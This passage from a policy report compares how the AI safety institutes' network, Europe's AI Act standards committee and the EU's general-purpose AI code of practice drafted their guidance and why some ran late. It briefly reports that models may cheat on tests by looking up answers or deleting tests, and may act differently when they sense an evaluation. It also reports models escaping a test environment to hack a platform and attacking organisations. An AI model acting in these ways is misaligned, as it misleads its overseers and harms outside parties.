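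Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) takes up the last of these. A general model that makes things up may invent a historical fact, but a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy, and an agent may then pay the wrong refund. Testers should therefore start with the failures that matter for the product, access the system as its users do, and copy its tools and memory in an isolated environment. They should assess both the result and how the system reached it. Singapore also suggests how to set a pass mark, which the Network's guidance does not attempt. Some failures are unacceptable however rarely they occur, and the developer has to fix them and test again. For everything else, testers can compare the system with its previous version, human performance or similar products. Singapore concedes that results from different deployments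 remain hard to compare, which is a large limitation because the Network exists to make results comparable.

France's institute addressed the question of priorities. According to UK AISI, it recommends first settling which decision a test will inform, then starting with light tests and going deeper only if they find something. Canada's institute addressed the question about secrecy in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by ISED, the country's innovation ministry. It recommends openness by default, with exceptions for dangerous material. It adds that report templates must stay flexible, without saying how flexible. It also cites a post by the EU AI Office's safety unit on the risks an evaluation tests for, which is relevant to the question about risk models.

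These are the views of individual institutes, and the Network has not adopted them. The July guidance still lists priorities for testers with few resources as an open question, although France was answering it at about the same time. Templates are the least settled of the five, even though a common template would be the simplest way to make two institutes' reports comparable.

### A network without a charter

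The Network is based on the Seoul Statement and its own mission statement, not on a treaty. At its founding, the members put off deciding the details of governance, structure and how often to meet. The announcements from San Francisco, San Diego and Seoul mention no common budget, permanent secretariat or voting rule.

When the Network was founded, NIST announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, meaning images, sound and text made by AI, but the money did not go to the Network. The total combines separate pledges from three governments and three private funders, including $3.8 million from the United States and $3 million from the Knight Foundation. It counts one year of South Korea's four-year, $7.2 million commitment. Each funder kept control of its share, and none of the money was for staff to draft common guidance.

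The failed attempt to rename the Network is the best evidence of how its members take decisions. The American institute, which held the chair, and the British institute, which succeeded it, had both already made that change at home. If opposition from "some members" was still enough to block it, the Network probably works by something close to unanimity. The change went through five months later, and the UK government announced it without explaining what had changed the opponents' minds.

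Deadlines were equally loose. Best practices for testing were a priority from the first day but had no deadline for 15 months. In February 2026, Britain promised the detailed guidance "later this year", and it kept that promise five months before the year ended.

### What the change of name did

The British announcement attributed the new name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. A more political reading is that replacing "safety" with measurement made agreement possible by keeping every member in the network. In February 2026 NIST justified American participation as a way to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. The American institute is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its tasks include protecting American technology from burdensome foreign regulation and securing American dominance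 of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. An institute with those instructions can readily agree that testers should keep their logs, because this doesn't require any company to change a product, but it could hardly sign a list of risks that ought to stop a release.

The dates fit this reading. All ten members stayed, and the Network issued the guidance within eight months of the renaming, after a year in which it ran joint tests but issued none. The dates also fit other explanations, because Britain took over the coordination at the same meeting, and NIST's draft appeared the following month and gave the members a text to work from. It is also unclear whether any member was about to leave. The South Korean official told Yoo that the members had agreed in Vancouver, before the renaming, to keep working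 together despite their differences.

The less favourable reading is that the narrower mandate removed the questions that mattered most. In San Francisco the members discussed synthetic content, model testing and risk assessment, but the Network has issued guidance only on testing. The July guidance excludes the interpretation of test results, which was one of the four original priorities. It explains how to measure a model's knowledge of virology reliably, but not what score should worry a health ministry. It also does not cover safety frameworks, the rules that AI companies write for themselves on handling dangerous capabilities. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) had urged the members to work towards consensus on these frameworks.

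The Network's guidance has many exclusions, including agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and tests of how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. Of the Network's three joint exercises, only the pilot on public benchmarks is clearly within the guidance's scope.

The second reading is plainly right about what is missing but weaker on the cause. When "safety" was still in the network's name, its members had agreed on only six adjectives to describe risk assessment. Whatever the politics, a common threshold for danger is much harder to agree on than a common way of keeping records. The guidance is still relevant to safety. It warns that models may cheat, such as by looking up answers online or deleting a test they would fail, and that they may behave differently when they notice signs of an evaluation. It asks testers to report any awareness of an evaluation that a model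 expresses, and notes that a model may be aware without mentioning it. A regulator who relied on a safety test without these checks could be badly misled.

The Network's guidance excludes human uplift studies, which measure whether AI helps people carry out a task better than they could with, say, an internet search. These studies are among the most direct ways to find out whether a model would help someone build a weapon. On 24 November 2026 the American institute published its own draft on the subject, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until 22 February 2027 ("SI" stands for super intelligence). If the Network builds on this draft, as it did on the last one, its narrower mandate will look like a first step; if the subject stays with the Americans, the mandate will look more like a limit. The Network has said only that it will next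 work on common problems in evaluation, especially those involving agents, and has given no date.

### Who uses the guidance

Nearly all the documented users of the guidance are members of the network. Australia's Department of Industry summarised it for the public in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, dated 24 July 2026, but the Australian institute had helped write the guidance. Canada's post on disclosure cites the guidance as a statement of good practice. As of early December 2026, no regulator, AI company or standards body appears to have said publicly that it follows the guidance or requires anyone else to.

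Four months is a short time, and private testers often don't publish their methods, so there may be users who aren't publicly known. Still, the American draft drew a more visible response from outsiders. A group of civil rights organisations sent NIST a *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which welcomed the draft and asked for a stronger and broader version. The letter doesn't show that anyone has used the draft. But the group had an address and a deadline for its objections, while the Network's announcements mention no public consultation on its own text. The clearest example of uptake of a document on this subject is the Network's own use of NIST AI 800-2.

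The EU AI Office is the Network member best placed to change this, because it also oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act. The EU's code of practice for these models requires evaluations to show internal validity (a result free of errors in the test itself), external validity and reproducibility. The Network's *Best Practice* cites that requirement in a footnote. The code came out a year earlier, so it cannot refer to *Best Practice*, but the AI Office could tell developers that it will accept following the Network's record-keeping rules as evidence of reproducibility. Companies would then have a reason to follow them.

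## Why did Europe's AI standards miss their deadline?

The Network's guidance is voluntary and had no deadline for most of the time it took to write. Europe's AI standards had a deadline from the start and can change a company's legal position, but they were late too. In 2023 the European Commission asked for standards on ten topics by April 2025. The first, on quality management, came out in July 2026, and by early December no other appears to have gained legal force. The original timetable allowed less than two years for work that usually takes three to five, which is enough to explain the first standard's delay. Most of the other topics are technically harder. The standards' writers faced no penalty for finishing late, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the law instead.

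### From request to legal force

The process begins when the Commission formally requests standards to support a law. CEN and CENELEC may refuse such a standardisation request, but they accepted the first one on AI, M/593, which the Commission adopted in May 2023. A second request, M/613, replaced it in June 2025. Its text, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), asks for test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria", where applicable, so that a company or an inspector can check whether a system complies.

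Experts in JTC 21's working groups write the drafts. They join through their national standards bodies and come from companies, universities, consumer groups and trade unions, among others. Seven European Commission officials follow the work. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that these officials explain the law and point out problems but neither draft nor vote.

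A finished draft goes to public enquiry. Each national standards body collects comments from anyone in its country, then votes on the draft. JTC 21 revises the text in response to the comments, and the national bodies normally hold a second vote, called the formal vote, on the final version.

CEN and CENELEC then publish the standard, and the Commission assesses it, checking whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether others could reproduce the tests. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal and the presumption of conformity begins. An annex matches the standard's clauses to the articles of the AI Act to show companies which legal requirements the presumption covers. The European Parliament or a member state can still object after the citation, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw it.

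### A deadline that kept moving

| When | Who | What they set or expected |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission | All the standards adopted by April 2025 |
| September 2024 | CEN and CENELEC | Significant delays, reported to the Commission |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC | Work likely to finish in 2026 |
| June 2025 | Commission | A new deadline (August 2025 in the request, August 2026 according to JTC 21's secretariat) |
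| September 2025 | JTC 21's secretariat | First standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026 |
| October 2025 | Technical boards of CEN and CENELEC | Key standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026 |

The request that the Commission signed on 23 June 2025 sets a delivery deadline of 31 August 2025, only 69 days later, although the Commission accepts in the preamble that the drafters need more time. The secretariat's slides for the Council of the EU, dated three months after the signing, give August 2026 instead. The date in the request is probably left over from an earlier draft, because Kroet (2025) had already reported an August 2025 deadline in April, in an article for the broadcaster Euronews. The request also runs until 28 February 2027, which fits an August 2026 deadline much better.

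The Commission's original deadline, 23 months after its request, was unrealistic from the start. CEN and CENELEC adopted the quality management standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was more than 14 months after the deadline but only about 38 months after the request. If work on the standard began with the request, it took close to the minimum of the usual three to five years.

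### Where the ten topics stand

The request lists ten topics, and JTC 21 has grouped some of them. The table gives the latest public information on each as of early December 2026.

| Topics in the request | JTC 21's document | State |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Adopted in July 2026, cited on 14 October 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Still a draft in July 2026 |
| Risk management | AI risk management | Apparently unpublished |
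| Quality and governance of datasets | Standards on datasets and on bias | Apparently unpublished |
| Logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness | AI trustworthiness framework | Apparently unpublished |
| Conformity assessment (checking that a system meets the rules) | Conformity assessment framework | Apparently unpublished |

The prefix "pr" marks a draft. The quality management standard was called prEN 18286 until it was adopted. iTeh Standards' *M/613*, a catalogue of documents written for the request, lists a 56-page draft. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) gives 1 July 2026 as the date of Slovenia's version of the cybersecurity draft.

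The first standard, EN 18286, has a much narrower legal effect than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) suggested when it announced that the standard "changes everything". If a company that sells software for ranking job applicants now follows EN 18286, the authorities must presume that its quality management meets Article 17 of the AI Act, which covers how the company organises its work, keeps its documents and monitors its product after sale. The company still has no cited standard for showing that the rankings are accurate enough, or that a human can oversee them properly.

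EN 18286 has still had more uptake than anything the Network has published, because a regulator has reviewed it and given it legal force. It is not yet clear whether companies will use it. The obligations it supports don't apply before December 2027, so companies have had little reason to announce that they follow it.

### Why the drafts took so long

An unrealistic deadline explains why the first standard was late, but not why most of the others are still unfinished. The secretariat and the Commission blame complexity. The secretariat also blames the need for consensus and an influx of inexperienced experts. Other possible causes are late changes to the law and a lack of suitable international standards.

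The most useful evidence is a review from February 2025, two months before the first deadline, in which about a dozen officials checked every draft against the Commission's checklist. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. So the drafts were still unfinished, not just waiting on a slow voting procedure. Disagreement may still have caused some of these problems, since experts who can't agree on a specific number can usually agree on a vague word like "appropriate".

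Adam Leon Smith, a standards expert who chairs the AIQI Consortium, argues that the Commission asked for standards in areas with no established state of the art. The order in which the standards are appearing supports this. The quality management standard came first, and committees have been writing standards for managing organisations for decades. Standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity require measuring the AI system itself, and the Network's joint exercises showed how easily two competent teams can measure the same model differently.

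But novelty can't be the whole explanation, because Europe also produces late standards on familiar subjects. Smith remarks that AI is probably a harder subject than cement, which is surely true, but he also notes that the revision of the European cement standard had dragged on for over a decade. Delays in cybersecurity standards for radio equipment forced nearly all manufacturers to plan for expensive outside assessments until 2025.

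In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith counts hundreds of experts from 35 countries on JTC 21, while the secretariat's slides mention more than 20 countries. Many of the experts had never drafted a standard before. The committee's size and consensus rule can help explain why all the standards were late, but not why quality management finished first, because they apply to the whole committee. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a better test of these explanations because it had different drafters and rules.

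Changes to the law probably added to the delay without being the main cause. The first request was based on the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, and negotiators were still changing the Act during 2023, when JTC 21 was already working on that request. The final Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, nine months before the standards were due, and the drafters then had to match their texts to its wording. But CEN and CENELEC were already reporting significant delays in September 2024, the month after the Act entered into force, and the second request kept the same topics and technical content as the first.

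The lack of suitable ISO texts explains less of the delay than one might expect. The second request lets JTC 21 build on an international standard only if it is compatible with the Act's purpose and approach, and ISO/IEC 42001 did not meet that condition for quality management. Yet JTC 21 finished quality management first, so having to write a new text evidently didn't prevent it from finishing, at least on a subject where it knew what such a text should look like.

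Technical difficulty therefore best explains the record, along with a deadline that was too short for any of the ten topics. But this conclusion rests on one finished standard, and work on quality management may have gone faster for reasons unrelated to its subject, such as a better working group or fewer objections from companies.

### A complaint about secrecy

The minutes of the working groups could show which obstacles held up each draft, but they are confidential. In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, asked the Commission for the minutes of the working group drafting the standards on risk and quality management, and for the names of the organisations that the experts in JTC 21 work for. The Commission replied in August that it held neither. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert,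 but not who employs them.

The group then complained to the Ombudsman, relying on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. The court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law in the *James Elliott* case of 2016, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them in a case brought by Public.Resource.Org. The group argued that if standards are law, the public should know who writes them. It said a few large companies dominated the process, and it wanted the Commission to publish minutes and affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests.

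In its reply, the Commission argued that a draft has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal, so the judgments don't apply to drafts or minutes. It said releasing these would also harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. On the balance of interests, it cited a March 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. It added that industry, as the main user of the standards, should naturally play a central part.

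Neither the survey nor the complaint establishes whether companies dominated the drafting, and neither side can prove its case without the records. A majority by headcount may not have most of the influence, especially if company experts can spend more time on drafting. It is also hard to tell how independent the "independent experts" are, because a consultant may be working for a client whom the other participants can't identify.

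On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, sided with the call for more openness, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). By then the Commission's argument had become weaker for EN 18286, which was cited in October. On the Commission's own reasoning, the standard has been part of EU law since then, and the public interest in disclosing the final text applies to it. The Commission's argument about minutes and drafts is unaffected. For now, outsiders who want to know why a draft is late must rely on accounts by the people responsible for it.

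### The shortcut of October 2025

By the autumn of 2025 the first deadline had passed and the high-risk rules were due to apply in less than a year. The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee their committees, met from 14 to 16 October and adopted two exceptional measures, set out in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. First, they asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts and then send them to the working groups for final comments. Second, if the public enquiry on a draft was positive, CEN and CENELEC would publish the standard without a formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next edition.

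Both measures face the objection that they weaken consensus. Experts outside the small group would see the text only when it was nearly finished and hard to change in any important way. Skipping the formal vote may do more harm. Suppose a consumer organisation points out during the enquiry that a clause would let companies test hiring software only on people they have hired before. Normally JTC 21 would have to consider this before the final vote. Under the exceptional procedure, CEN and CENELEC could publish the clause unchanged and promise to look at it later. If the Commission cited the standard, companies could rely on the clause in the meantime. Smith describes heated debates among the experts about working methods, participation rules and governance.

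CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary and that the working groups would still see every draft before the enquiry, which would remain open to everybody. They had also consulted the organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers. This reply addresses the charge of secrecy better than the complaint about comments, because being able to comment matters less if nobody has to act on the comments before publication. The main remaining protection is that the Commission can refuse to cite a defective standard, but it checks the text against the law and does not assess whether the experts agree.

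There is little evidence that the measures sped up the standards. EN 18286, the only finished standard, can't have been one of the six that the small group still had to complete, because its draft was about to go to enquiry when the boards met. In September 2025, before the boards acted, the secretariat already expected the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, and EN 18286 came out at the start of the third. Skipping the formal vote may have saved time at the end, but the forecast gives no reason to think the standard came out earlier than it otherwise would have.

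The measures may have prevented a longer delay to the other drafts, but nobody can observe how long that delay would have been. The cybersecurity standard could still meet the target of the fourth quarter of 2026 if its enquiry went well. With only a few weeks left, it is unlikely that all the others will.

### How the law moved to fit the standards

The lack of standards did not by itself prevent the high-risk rules from applying. In *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*, Kroet reports a Commission spokesman's reminder that standards are voluntary. A company may show compliance in another way, but this would cost more and leave it less certain that the authorities would accept its evidence. Small firms would struggle most, since they can't easily pay lawyers and engineers to work out what "appropriate" accuracy means.

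In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal linked the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support for companies, but the final law sets fixed dates. The European Parliament and Council (2026) approved it on 16 and 29 June respectively, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

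The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets these dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Postponement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

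The change from a conditional start to fixed dates changes the drafters' incentives. Some of the experts in JTC 21 work for companies that will have to obey the rules. If the rules could not start until the standards were ready, a company that disliked the rules would gain from every month of delay. Under fixed dates, that company has to comply whether or not the standards are ready, and a late standard makes compliance harder.

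The law's preamble attributes the postponement partly to late standards, but also to late guidance and delays in setting up national authorities. The Commission itself missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, the second deadline it had missed for that document, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. Even if every standard had been on time, the EU might have had to postpone the rules because some countries had nobody to enforce them.

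Without the postponement, though, companies would have come under the high-risk rules before the Commission had cited any standard. It cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, 73 days after the rules were originally due to apply to hiring systems and the other Annex III uses.

The Omnibus also adds to the standards bodies' work by calling on the Commission to request further standards "without undue delay" for products covered by both the AI Act and another safety law. These must build on the AI Act standards cited in the Official Journal, so the drafters can't finish them properly until the first set is complete. Machinery is handled separately, with the Commission writing AI requirements into the machinery rules. Manufacturers may rely on AI Act standards until there are AI standards for machinery.

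### A deadline with no penalty

The second request obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every three months and to warn the Commission promptly of serious problems, but it sets no penalty for late delivery. The Commission's one credible threat was to write its own "common specifications", which Article 41 of the AI Act allows where standards are missing or inadequate. These would also carry a presumption of conformity. But the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write them, though it might reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. The drafters therefore had little reason to fear that the Commission would take over their work. When they missed the deadline, they got a later one, which left the companies that needed the standards facing uncertainty.

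Such a deadline is closer to a forecast than a constraint. JTC 21's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (December 2025), published by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), said the Omnibus was not expected to significantly affect the work on standards. This is reassuring, because it means the drafters were not expected to relax once the law was delayed. It also suggests that companies' compliance deadline did not set the committee's pace.

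A penalty would not necessarily have produced usable standards on time. CEN and CENELEC can refuse a request, and a threat of punishment would make refusal more attractive. Judging by the February 2025 review, forcing them to meet the April deadline would have produced drafts on ten topics with gaps in detail and scope, which the Commission would probably have declined to cite.

A smaller request might have worked better. The second request allowed the standards bodies to propose changes to its scope as well as its deadline, and the Commission could have asked for two or three standards first, leaving accuracy and robustness until the ways of measuring them were more mature. Instead it kept all ten topics and changed the date. With a smaller request, the hardest standards, which may matter most for safety, might have come last or never. But roughly this has happened anyway, and companies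 weren't able to plan for it.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed reforms to make European standardisation faster and give smaller companies more of a voice, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). These aims may conflict, since JTC 21's secretariat attributed the committee's delay partly to the number of inexperienced newcomers.

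The remaining AI standards will probably be finished under the old system, and the new legal date leaves less time than it seems to. EN 18286 took 94 days to go from adoption to citation. If CEN and CENELEC published all the other standards on the last day of 2026 and the Commission worked at the same speed, it would cite them in early April 2027, about eight months before the rules for hiring software and the other Annex III uses apply. A two-month delay in publication would run past 28 February 2027, when the request expires, and the Commission would probably have to extend it again.

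## Why was the EU code of practice finished sooner than the standards?

The AI Act also led to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which came out nearly on time. The code sets out how developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can meet their duties under the Act. It took about 11 months from the call for participants to publication, while the first high-risk standard took about 38. The code's drafters could settle disputes without anyone's consent, and they could leave the hardest questions of measurement to the companies. Both freedoms probably saved time, though it is hard to say how much each saved.

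### How the chairs wrote it

The EU AI Act's *Article 56* required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act entered into force. In its call for participants, the Commission's AI Office (2024) said this timetable required an "efficient and streamlined" process. It appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The other three covered systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models.

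Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting on 30 September 2024. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, puts participation in the first round of drafting at nearly 1,400. Participants could send written comments, question the chairs and answer polls, according to the European Commission, but the chairs wrote the text.

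The rounds were short. The chairs released a first draft on 14 November and gave participants two weeks to respond, and they received 354 written submissions. The first three drafts failed to satisfy the participants, according to Marcelin and Apraxine. The fourth had a mixed reception, and the Commission published it as the final version on 10 July 2025, 69 days after the legal deadline. On 1 August the AI Office and the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, published an assessment that found the code adequate. The duties that the code explains began to apply the next day.

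### The code beside the standards

| | Code of practice | Standards for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | Independent chairs appointed by the AI Office | Experts who join JTC 21 through national standards bodies |
| Who can block the text | The Commission and the AI Board, by finding it inadequate | National bodies, by voting against it; the Commission, by declining to cite it |
| If the text is late | The Commission may write common rules | The Commission may write common specifications |
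| Scope | 40 measures on transparency, copyright, and safety and security | Ten topics, from data quality to cybersecurity |
| Legal effect | Signatories can use it to show compliance | Presumption of conformity, once cited |
| Time to publication | About 11 months | About 38 months for the first standard |

According to the European Commission, the code has a weaker legal effect than a standard because it brings no presumption of conformity. Companies that sign the code can use it to show compliance, while those that don't must do so by other means. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty.

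### What the safety chapter requires

The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. While drafting, the chairs assumed that the chapter would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

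Each company writes a framework for managing the risks from its models. The framework must cover attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. It may release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable with a safety margin. It must also send the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the day of release, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

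A company's deadline for first reporting an incident depends on the harm. It has two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. The count starts when the company learns that its model was involved.

Under the code, qualified independent evaluators must test a model before release, in addition to the company's own staff. They should get enough time and, where needed, access to a version with the fewest safeguards. The code considers at least 20 business days appropriate in most cases. A company can skip outside testing if the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must justify this to the AI Office. After release, the company must generally give enough independent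 evaluators free access. It may not retaliate against those who follow the rules, and it can't normally delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

These procedures are specific enough for an inspector to check, but the level of acceptable risk is not. For example, one company might set its biological risk tier at useful help to a novice, and another at useful help to a trained virologist. Both tiers are measurable, and both companies could write a justification. The same model might then need extra safeguards at the first company and none at the second. The code is easier to apply than the Network's guidance, but both lack a common threshold for danger.

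### Who signed, and how the Commission uses the code

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the largest Chinese developers, are not on the list.

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce the duties behind the code. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that shortly before that date OpenAI published an account of how its practices align with the code.

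The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they show the office expects companies to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If this reading is right, the voluntary code also serves as a checklist for companies that refused to sign it. In October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that requests to developers covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of use (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The code's safety chapter has provisions on all three.

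The first hard cases involve two of the code's signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that one of its models had attacked three organisations during testing. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI breach from a company blog post. OpenAI may still have met the code's five-day reporting limit, because it could have published the post within that time.

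Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and, generally, testing before release. The code asks companies to manage risk throughout a model's life, including development before release, but a voluntary code can't extend the law it implements. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission says only that it is assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

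The code therefore has far more documented uptake than the Network's guidance, but there is less evidence that it has made any model safer. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three civil society groups pointed out that the code's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

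### Why the code was faster

A difficult subject evidently delays a document much more if the document has to resolve the difficulty, which would help explain why the standards took longer than the code. Nobody has a settled way to measure the risk of losing control of an AI model, but the code's chairs still finished a text on the subject in under a year by requiring "state-of-the-art" tests without specifying them. JTC 21 has less room to do this, because the Commission asked it for objectively verifiable criteria where applicable.

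The chairs also gave up some precision. Article 56 allows for key performance indicators, which measure whether a commitment is achieving its aim, "as appropriate". The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained none and told readers not to expect any in the final text. Parts of the code still needed clarifying after publication. In October 2026, more than 15 months after the code came out, the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of how to interpret just one of the safety chapter's ten commitments, on who inside a company is responsible for risk. Its abstract promises a detailed checklist for the measure that most needs clarification. A standards committee would be expected to settle more of these questions before publication.

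The small number of companies involved is only part of the reason the code was finished sooner. Only 5 to 15 companies might have to follow the safety chapter, but the copyright and transparency chapters apply to every developer of general-purpose models. Around 1,000 participants also discussed the drafts, more than the hundreds of experts on JTC 21. A large group therefore doesn't have to slow a text down if its members can comment on it but can't block it.

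The copyright chapter shows how much it mattered that the chairs could decide without consensus. Rights-holders wanted strict technical limits on the use of their works in training, while developers wanted more freedom. The code commits developers to obey robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated visitors to a website should avoid, and to respect other suitable machine-readable signals. According to Marcelin and Apraxine, many rights-holders considered robots.txt inadequate but hadn't agreed on a replacement. Under a consensus rule, sustained opposition from such an important group could have held up the text.

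The chairs also had the advantage of starting after the Act was final, while JTC 21 started from a proposal that was still changing. But the first standard came out almost two years after the Act entered into force, so this can explain only part of the gap.

The effect of the deadline is harder to judge. The chairs missed the May deadline but published the code 23 days before 2 August 2025, when companies' duties began and the Commission could have started writing common rules itself. This suggests that the August date put more pressure on them. The Commission had a similar fallback for the standards but no plans to use it, and the high-risk rules were still more than a year away when JTC 21 missed its first deadline.

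### Complaints about access and lobbying

Drafting the code quickly made the process somewhat less legitimate. Article 56 says the AI Office may invite model developers to take part in drafting, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process". Developers also had their own workshops with the chairs, where participants could repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The European Commission promised all participants high-level minutes of these meetings, which would show the topics but probably not which company had asked for what.

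*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that industry significantly shaped the code. It cites an article by Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati, who argued on 30 June 2025, ten days before the code was published, that American companies were weakening the text. The number of commitments on systemic risk fell from 16 in the third draft to ten in the final version, but this is weak evidence of lobbying because drafters can merge commitments without dropping duties. The performance indicators were already gone by March, so pressure in the final weeks can't explain their absence.

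The chairs of the safety chapter replied that they had taken feedback from developers, civil society and independent experts, and had made difficult trade-offs. They called their own code the best framework of its kind in the world. Some technology companies made the opposite complaint, that the code went beyond the Act. Complaints from both sides make it unlikely that the companies simply got what they wanted, but don't show that the chairs found the right balance.

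The consensus procedure has its own legitimacy problems. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) argued that consumer groups lack the money to take part properly in standards committees, and that the European Parliament has no binding veto over the resulting standards. The code was more open in one respect, since the Commission published successive drafts for anyone to compare, while JTC 21's working-group minutes remain confidential. However, JTC 21's procedure gives national bodies a vote, which no participant in the code had.

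### What the comparison can support

Both texts missed their legal deadlines, so a deadline alone isn't enough to produce a text on time. The two cases also show that one person or a small group with authority over the wording can finish despite objections that would make it hard for a committee to reach consensus. They can't show that JTC 21 would have finished its ten topics in a year under appointed chairs, because the chairs would still have had to find, for example, a way to test the accuracy of hiring software.

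Lawmakers chose a code partly because formal standardisation didn't suit the short timetable, according to *Regulating AI Agents*. They could also accept a less exact text, because standards were supposed to supplement it later. Comparing the speed of the two therefore overstates how much time a change of drafter alone would save.

Two upcoming cases could show more clearly how much of the difference in speed is due to authority and how much to precision. In the first, a small group within JTC 21 is meant to take over six delayed drafts, which changes who writes them but not their topics or legal effect. The second is the future standards for general-purpose models. If a consensus committee takes four years to cover the same subjects as the code's safety chapter, a difference in subject could not explain the delay. The explanation would still depend on whether the committee spent those years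 arguing over the wording or working out the tests that the code's chairs left to the companies.

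## How long does a worldwide AI standard take, and what can a tester do with it?

Europe's first AI standard, which was needed for a law, took about 38 months. SC 42, the worldwide committee for AI standards, has no legal deadline, yet two of its main documents took about as long. ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI inside an organisation, took roughly 40 months, and ISO/IEC 23894, on managing AI risks, took 44. Both have been adopted more widely than the Network's guidance, but neither specifies how many attempts a tester should give a model.

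### From proposal to publication

The *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2025) lists 49 national standards bodies as participating members, which vote, and 26 as observers, as of September 2025. An early membership list from SC 42 has 22 participating members, including the United States, China and Russia. The committee first met in Beijing in April 2018.

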